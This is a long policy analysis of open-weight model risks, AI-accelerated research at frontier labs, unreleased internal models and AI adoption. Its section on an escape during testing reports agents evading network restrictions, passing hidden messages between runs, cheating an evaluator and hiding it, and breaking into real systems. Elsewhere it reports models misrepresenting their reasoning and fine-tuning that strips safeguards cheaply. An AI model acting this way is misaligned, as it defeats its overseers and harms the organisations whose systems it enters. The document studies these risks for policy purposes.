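Few developers of open-weight models run the tests that this form of release calls for. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

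*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says any worst-case assessment of open weights must cover harmful fine-tuning, but finds it unclear how to estimate the results rigorously. If one team of evaluators fails to make a model dangerous, another team, or the same team with a larger budget, might still succeed.

### What modification takes away

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people who have the weights can undo these safeguards. It adds that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do so.

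Builders can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which users did this through minor, seemingly harmless fine-tuning. Standard tests often missed the change. A firm that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions could therefore weaken its safeguards without knowing it.

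After any fine-tuning, the original developer's safety results no longer describe the model in use. The builder who changed the model is the only party certain to have access to the new version, and may lack the expertise to test it. Regulators may not notice the change, because fine-tuning uses far less computing than the training-compute thresholds in some laws.

### Specialised models for biology

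Some relatively small models are important. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. By learning to fill in missing parts of a sequence, it picks up patterns that help scientists predict how a mutation will affect a protein. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes specialised biological models as smaller than frontier language models and typically open-weight, which makes them easier to train, share and modify.

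Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained a series of protein language models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, each on about 315 billion tokens. The largest had three billion parameters. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter for each token, training it took about 5.7 × 10²¹ calculations, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. At the chip speed and rental price the paper uses elsewhere, that would cost roughly $19,000, which a university department could afford.

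Academic and non-profit groups have produced some of the best-known biology models, including the University of Washington's RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, and the Arc Institute's Evo 2, which works with DNA. Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A university that trains such a model from scratch is neither a frontier lab nor a downstream builder. Anyone who then adapts the model is downstream of the university.

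These models speed up useful research, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The developers of some of them, including Evo 2, therefore leave many viral sequences out of the training data. When Maiwald and colleagues tested this filtering, it made their models worse at predicting viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of chip time, though it also requires suitable data and some skill in machine learning. The tests measured only predictions about proteins, which is far short of making a pathogen.

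The result is discouraging because filtering is the most durable protection developers have found for open weights. The cost of reversing it rose with model size and might be a more serious obstacle for a very large model. But Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing the filtering in an earlier experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model would also cost less than $100.

### What builders can create, unlock or only wait for

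Builders can create specialised skills when they have data or expertise that the developer lacked and a way to tell good results from bad. Harvey had both when it made Tenet. The protein models suggest that builders can even restore knowledge that a developer deliberately left out, if the data exist elsewhere. Scaffolds for finding software flaws also count as specialised skills, because the builder creates the tools and the search strategy. A builder who creates a skill can reasonably be considered the source of its effects, at least until a stronger general model can do the same work without the builder's additions.

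Other abilities are already in the model, and builders only unlock them. For example, a model may refuse a question it could answer, or find a solution on only one attempt in fifty. Much of GPT-OSS's improvement in biology came from unlocking such abilities, and PSI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture may have as well. In these cases, the developer created the ability, and the builder decided when and for what purpose people would use it.

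Downstream builders mostly have to wait for new models to improve general abilities, such as planning a long task, noticing errors and recovering from them. OpenAI's researchers could not improve these abilities much in GPT-OSS with their best methods, but later open-weight models were far better at them. Loss of control depends heavily on these abilities, because people would struggle to stop a system only if it could act competently on its own for a long time.

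A builder can get a capability sooner by using more computing on each task, which helps if the model already succeeds occasionally. It can also pay for extensive further training, as Cursor did when it made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The more a company spends on such training, the more it becomes a model developer itself.

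## The case that the largest impacts will come from inside frontier labs

Frontier developers already use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare the next round of training. Some researchers think this will put a few labs so far ahead that AI's largest effects will start inside them, perhaps before anyone outside has used the models responsible. The argument has four premises:

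- AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.
- Only companies with the best models and a great deal of computing can take full advantage of this.
- Their lead over everyone else therefore grows.
- The decisive effects come from that lead, and some may come before any release.

This process is called recursive self-improvement because each generation of AI would help build a better one. There is now good evidence for the speed-up, but the claim that a lead would produce decisive effects relies much more on prediction.

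### One project or a whole economy

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at such work could design a better machine and so start an "intelligence explosion".

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about where such an explosion would happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden take-off.

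Yudkowsky thought that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because an AI that could improve its own design would use every gain to make further improvements, without involving outsiders. His 2008 post *Total Nano Domination* compares this to nanotechnology. A small lead in nanotechnology might not give a group much power directly, but the group could use it to automate its own manufacturing, stop depending on outside suppliers and gain power very quickly.

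Hanson also expected fast change. He thought people would learn to copy human minds into computers, and that the economy might then double in size within months. But he expected the whole economy to take part. In his view, most innovation comes from many people making small improvements, and ideas leak between organisations through trade, hiring and imitation. Firms also buy most of what they need from specialists who do the work better, so a project that cut itself off would fall behind. In his essay "Dreams of Autarky", he argued that people tend to overestimate how self-sufficient a group can be.

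AI's development since then supports parts of both accounts. Hanson was right that it would need inputs from the whole economy. Frontier labs buy chips, electricity and, increasingly, practice tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts in fields such as private equity to design simulated workplaces, which labs buy by the thousand to train their models. Interconnects also describes frontier development as the accumulation of small and medium improvements.

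Yudkowsky was closer to right about who would hold the result. A lab can buy from thousands of suppliers and still keep the model they helped make. But the suppliers also sell to rival labs, which helps explain why there are several leading labs rather than one.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI now speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and benchmark scores.

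METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
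| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR is unsure how far it applies to real-world work.

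The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the first explanation is correct, much of the acceleration would disappear.

Outsiders cannot settle the question. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Partway through the review, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

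Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and invertedpassion points out that evidence of AI speeding up its research would help the sale. But Anthropic also had a reason to play down the speedup, since its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Its published risk report in August put the gain in research speed at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read an unpublished version, in which Anthropic conceded that the gain might be more than double. On 10 November, in an amended filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

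METR took no payment for the assessment, though it acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies for criticising the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. He adds that the faster pace is hard to see in Anthropic's released models and becomes clear only when its internal models are included.

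### How much faster the researchers work

Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a lab needs researchers who work much more than twice as fast to improve its models twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and a "compute multiplier", which measures how efficiently its methods use that compute. The growth rates of the two therefore add. If training compute grows at rate *c* and the multiplier at rate *s*, doubling the combined rate while *c* stays the same requires the multiplier to grow at 2*s* + *c*. That is 2.5 to 3 times its old rate if *c* is between 0.5*s* and *s*. She rounds this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

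Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each. Raising output 2 to 3 times with the same computing then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

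Karthik Tadepalli doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a company with more productive researchers has every reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tripling the pace with the same number of chips requires about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not refute his argument, which is about the chips used for experiments.

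Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argues that the parts of research other than coding could limit how much AI speeds it up. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged in May, but writing code is only part of research. Under the strictest assumption Kwa considers, researchers cannot skip or speed up their other tasks. If those tasks took half of a researcher's time, the researcher's output would at most double even if AI wrote code instantly. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. But METR has reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw "signs of life".

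These objections concern the cause of Anthropic's progress and do not show that it was slower than METR estimated. The cause affects what will happen next, because AI labour could multiply quickly as models improve, but chips take time to make and install.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to come faster than the last. Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency takes *k* times as much research as the last one, and the last one lets the lab do *g* times as much research per month. The next doubling then takes *k*/*g* times as long. Progress keeps accelerating if this ratio stays below 1 and slows down if it stays above 1.

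A doubling of efficiency could let a lab run twice as many AI workers on the same chips. With no extra computing for experiments, Greenblatt's formula gives a *g* of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next doubling then takes 18% less time than the last if *k* is 1.2, and 9% more if *k* is 1.6. Smarter models would raise *g* further, because they would do better work as well as more of it.

Nobody outside the labs knows *k*. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) says the finding applies to a one-year horizon. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating the trend would mean superintelligence within a year. A single year of doubled progress is weak evidence for that extrapolation, but it would be equally rash to assume that the acceleration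 will stop by itself.

### Who can take advantage of it

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, draws a conclusion about policy from the need for both good models and many chips. The author, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, regards recursive self-improvement as the greatest current danger from AI. Today's open-weight models cannot drive it, the post argues, because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough on their own. Companies outside the frontier also lack the computing to use them this way, and the labs' internal models are far ahead and probably pulling further away. The author therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, and does not think this requires a ban on open weights.

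The evidence for the compute gap is good. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 already showed a large gap in training. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than ordinary users do. That number is rough, but the advantage is real, because even a customer with the same model could not use it on the same scale.

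Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, observes that only a few organisations, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, run thousands of AI agents at once on their own work. He is sceptical of alarm about AI. He thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern, and he regards the step from recent incidents to human extinction as almost religious. Tadepalli's objection also supports the claim that few organisations can take part. If chips for experiments explain much of the acceleration, followers with few chips will find it harder to match.

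It is less clear that the gap is growing. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with open-weight developers, and followers have trailed the best released models by a fairly steady number of months. Followers can sometimes copy what causes an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, which seemed to come from reasoning models, and DeepSeek published an open-weight reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first.

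Models may be getting harder to copy. A developer could distil an older chatbot by training on its complete answers. Interconnects argues that for agents, the most valuable ingredients are the training environments and the prompts that place agents in them, and that labs can hide these more easily. It therefore predicts that the gap will grow.

The case for leaving open weights alone also weakens over time. If open models keep trailing by months, one will eventually match the model that sped up Anthropic's research in 2026. A large Chinese cloud company or a government could then run it on thousands of chips. A halt that applied only to today's leaders would bring that moment closer, because the followers would catch up with leaders who had stopped advancing. The followers would then be frontier developers too, and the halt would have to include them.

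### Several leaders instead of one

Yudkowsky's scenario had one winner, but in October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and a month later both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP. If AI speeds up research in both labs by a similar amount, neither gains on the other, but both move further ahead of everyone else.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the labs' leaders said publicly in September that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A lab that paused could fall behind while the others continued.

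Competition among frontier labs reduces the power of each one, because a customer or government that one lab refuses can go to another. But competition does little to move power outside this group of labs. One lab could also pull ahead quickly if improvement compounds, since a one-month lead would amount to more and more progress.

### Models that stay inside

Labs can use a model for research without selling it. Anthropic said in August that it relied heavily on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

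By November the gap between internal and public models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released, and some want their companies to stop training new ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Labs could then sell outsiders the results of a model's work, or narrow products for science and business, without giving them access to the model itself.

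Downstream builders can rent a released model and find uses its developer never thought of, but they can't do this with a model that a lab keeps internal. Keeping models internal may reduce misuse by outsiders while leaving a few companies to make more of the choices about what AI is for. It also does not remove the danger of an AI system escaping control. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

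### What the mathematics shows

The labs' proofs are the clearest public sign of what their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Outsiders had no way to know such work was possible until the labs announced these results.

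This is good evidence that the ability to produce major discoveries is concentrated in the labs. But outsiders can do comparable work when a lab gives them access, as PSI's researchers did when they proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a non-public Anthropic model.

The benefits of these proofs are also spread widely. Once a lab has published a theorem, any mathematician can use it, and anyone can check the proof with a program such as Lean without having to trust the lab. If the labs had kept their results secret, they might have gained an advantage from some of them, especially in fields such as cryptography.

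Mathematics also needs less from the outside world than almost any other subject. When a model proposes a new drug, chemists still have to make it, doctors have to test it on patients, often for years, and regulators have to approve it. A better battery needs a factory. In these fields Hanson's point about dependence still holds, and a lab whose research team worked ten times faster would spend much of its time waiting for others.

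A lab waits much less when a task can be done entirely on computers. Its models can improve other models, write software or break into networks without a clinic or a factory. If anything like Yudkowsky's original scenario occurs, it will probably start with this kind of work.

### An escape during testing

Unreleased models have already caused some harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message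 board, agents in new runs built another within days.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations.

No downstream builder could have stopped the OpenAI incident, because none had the models, so OpenAI easily passes the prevention test. The damage was limited, but a scientific panel set up under the United Nations warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable systems.

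Organizations outside the labs can also run a capable model carelessly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute ran those tests itself, so it was the deployer.

The labs nonetheless plan to give their models more of the work that would need watching. Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of AI development soon, while people only read reports and results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning or misrepresent it, which makes it harder for the remaining people to check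 the work.

### Which impacts the argument covers

The argument is most convincing for loss of control. Labs run the most capable systems before anyone else does, give them the most computing power, and use them for work that could make them even more capable. An accident inside a lab could happen before any outside builder or regulator knew the model existed.

The argument also applies well to concentration of power, though the power need not stay with the companies. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company complied. A government that can give such an order might also demand the use of an unreleased model. A state would then decide how to use an advantage that a few labs had created.

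The risk of large-scale misuse only partly supports this case. A lab may be the first to develop a dangerous ability, but terrorists cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it. The danger grows when the lab releases the model or an open-weight developer matches it.

The argument is not much help in judging frequent harms and most productive uses, which seldom need the newest model. Even if the labs' lead became very large, the effects people encounter in daily life could still come mostly from many different users of older models.

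## The case that the largest impacts will come from wide adoption

A new capability does nothing for the economy until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but only over decades, because organisations take that long to change how they work. If they are right, most of AI's effect on the economy will come from the people who put it to use, even though a few labs supply the models.

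### Why diffusion takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, such as a better way of training models; companies turn it into products; people and firms start to use them; and whole industries reorganise their work, training and rules around the technology. Faster progress in a laboratory does not speed up this last stage, diffusion, in places like hospitals and tax offices.

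Their best-known example is the electric motor. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor to suit the order of the work and retrained their staff, which took about forty years.

Products can also fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, offered a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests, but outside researchers who checked it in a hospital found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Users often have to discover such failures themselves, which slows adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm.

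The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), turned this dependence on adoption into a formula:

gain in productivity = share of tasks on which firms use AI × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, and that firms would find this profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4% on those tasks, productivity would rise by only about 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu based the savings on experiments with early chatbots and left out major scientific discoveries, so his figure is probably far too low for the models of late 2026.

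The formula is still useful because it shows that doubling either factor doubles the gain. Labs largely determine how much a model can save on a task, and users decide how many tasks to give it. A better model also makes more tasks worth handing over, so nobody can divide the credit neatly between labs and users.

### Diffusion and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He compares three industrial revolutions and concludes that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses a general technology than on dominating a new industry, the explanation many scholars give.

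In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through many industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and became the leading industrial economy. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms used computers in more of the economy, and the United States kept its economic lead.

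Three cases cannot prove Ding's argument, since the countries also differed in size, resources and politics. His argument is also about economic growth over decades, and a country could suffer a catastrophic attack, or lose a war to a better-equipped rival, long before slow diffusion showed up in its growth figures. The argument therefore applies best to productive uses of AI and to power that rests on a large economy.

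### How fast adoption can go

The writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply argues that people are already adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, and that doctors and lawyers use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people have tried AI, but they think most use it lightly. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

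Spending on AI has since grown too quickly for customers to be asking only occasional questions. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) covers the company's results for the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was almost four times that of all of 2025. But a firm can spend heavily on AI without reorganising its work, so the spending does not show that diffusion is complete or even well advanced.

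Firms may need to reorganise less for AI agents than they did for electric motors, because an agent can operate the software a firm already has. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also do little to prevent an accident inside a lab or stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### Where researchers have measured gains

Most careful measurements of AI's effect on productivity come from office work. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually gave them an AI assistant. With it, the agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the most experienced barely gained. An outside firm had built the assistant by fine-tuning an OpenAI model for customer service, so a frontier lab, a downstream builder and a deployer all contributed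 to this gain.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time than those without it, and graders rated their work 18% better. The workers used the lab's own product directly, not one made by a downstream builder.

Results for programmers vary more. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that developers with GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product that used OpenAI's models, completed 26% more tasks. But in METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, usually Cursor with Claude, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Early data from METR's follow-up suggested a speed-up,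 but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

Gains on single tasks can fail to show up in wider statistics. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, but the study found no effect on pay or recorded hours.

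This evidence supports part of the diffusion argument. The same kind of model produced large gains in one workplace and none in another, so the setting and the user matter. But the studies mostly cover models from 2022 to 2025, and they provide little evidence about agents that complete a day's programming on their own or about the discoveries that labs announced in late 2026.

### What share of use goes to open-weight models

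Wide adoption can happen without outside builders. An office worker who types a question into ChatGPT is using the lab's own product. Judging how much adoption comes from builders, and how much of that is permissionless, requires evidence about which models people use and how they reach them.

The largest public study of this kind, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. Closed models from outside China handled about 70% of tokens on average between November 2024 and November 2025, but the share handled by open-weight models grew to roughly a third by the end of that period. Chinese open-weight models went from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

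Staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z wrote the study, and OpenRouter gains when customers want to choose among many models. They call its data a representative view of how people use language models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, because its selection of models and its user base are limited and the figures are skewed towards models that are hard to get elsewhere.

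OpenRouter's figures could overstate or understate the open-weight share of AI use. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and large firms that buy from a lab or its cloud partner, which would make closed models look less popular than they are. They also leave out everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. The study ends before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so the open-weight share may have risen since.

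Newer evidence comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which searched 21 million scientific articles and identified 157,446 whose authors used a language model in their research between January 2023 and June 2026. Many of these articles compare several models, so those that rely on a single model family are a better test of preference. Among them, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. The share using open-weight families reached 44.0%, and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of that.

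Much of that growth came from China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 52% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used an open-weight model, compared with about 28% of papers without a visible Chinese connection. The 28% figure is close to OpenRouter's share, but the two measure very different things. Some of scientists' reasons for preferring open weights, such as being able to rerun an experiment on exactly the same model years later, may not apply to businesses.

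### What downloads count

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading language models from Hugging Face by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion and American ones for 723 million.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much people use each model. A download is any request for a model's files, including those from programs that fetch the same model every time they run a test. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are much weaker than frontier models. On OpenRouter, by contrast, DeepSeek's large models lead among open-weight models. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find the same broad trends in other measures.

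Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the site's complete records. They cleaned the data by counting at most one download per user per day, and only for models less than a year old. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half, even though the researchers credited downloads of a modified model to whoever made the original. Google, Meta and OpenAI once had 40% to 60% of downloads between them.

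Longpre and colleagues also found a growing number of intermediaries who adapt other people's models. Some fine-tune them or add an artistic style to an image generator. Others quantise them, storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The most downloaded publisher of new models in the year to August 2025 was an account that repackages models for people to run at home. This work brings existing capabilities to more people without creating new ones.

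Builders who modify models also tend to use the same few suppliers. By February 2026, 69% of the new fine-tuned and adapted models that Lambert and Brand tracked were based on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba kept future versions closed, a large part of the open ecosystem would be affected.

### Where the money goes

Frontier labs earn far more from AI than these usage shares might suggest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, sets out the company's sales up to June, and the filing in November added the third quarter:

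| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion |

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and the company returned to an operating loss, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year in July.

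Revenue overstates the gap in use between closed and open-weight models, because open-weight models are much cheaper. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found them 70% to 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability. If open-weight models handled a third of all tokens at an average discount of 80%, they would receive only about 9% of the spending.

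Revenue also does not show who had the idea for a use. Anthropic earns money both from Claude subscriptions and from start-ups whose products send requests to Claude. Harvey designed its own product for law firms, but until it trained its own model, part of what the firms paid went to the labs whose models it rented.

Still, labs increasingly sell finished products as well. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest driver of the company's growth. By February 2026 it was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, or about $625 million a quarter, which is 13% of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. Its share had probably grown by the autumn, but in February most of the company's income still came from other uses of Claude. That month Anthropic also released tools for legal and other office work, which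 put it in competition with some of its customers.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Jared Grogan argues that open-weight models have caught up with the frontier, so training a large model no longer protects a company from competitors, and that firms that build applications are displacing the labs. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since he wrote in March, and measurements by Epoch AI and AISI still put open-weight models several months behind the frontier.

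Grogan may still be right about prices. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported complaints from business customers about their bills. One company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the recycling company Mill, told Axios that some open models were "as good without the price tag". But many customers keep paying several times more for closed models, so they presumably see a difference in quality, reliability or support.

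Investors also seem to treat closed and open-weight models differently. Björkegren compared the interest rates on long-term US government bonds before and after 47 model releases. Rates fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open-weight one. One explanation is that investors expect open models to spread through the economy differently. He warns that other explanations are possible and that he has little data, so the result is only weak evidence that who can use a model matters as well as what it can do.

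### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers work alongside an AI model. The start-up Anysphere made it by modifying Microsoft's open-source editor, Visual Studio Code, and connecting it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. GitHub had already launched an AI programming assistant, Copilot, in 2021, but Cursor became one of the most successful products built on frontier models by companies other than the labs. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released their own coding agents, so two of Cursor's suppliers were also its competitors.

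Cursor responded by getting closer to making models itself. It trained Composer 2 from the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so no American lab could withdraw the model. In April 2026 it began training models with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the partners were aiming to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The result was Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.6 followed in August.

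SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Moon (*SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, 2026). Cursor (2026) said it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Yu sees the deal as a step towards one company controlling compute, models and applications (*SpaceX-Cursor acquisition closes the loop between AI compute, models and applications*, 2026).

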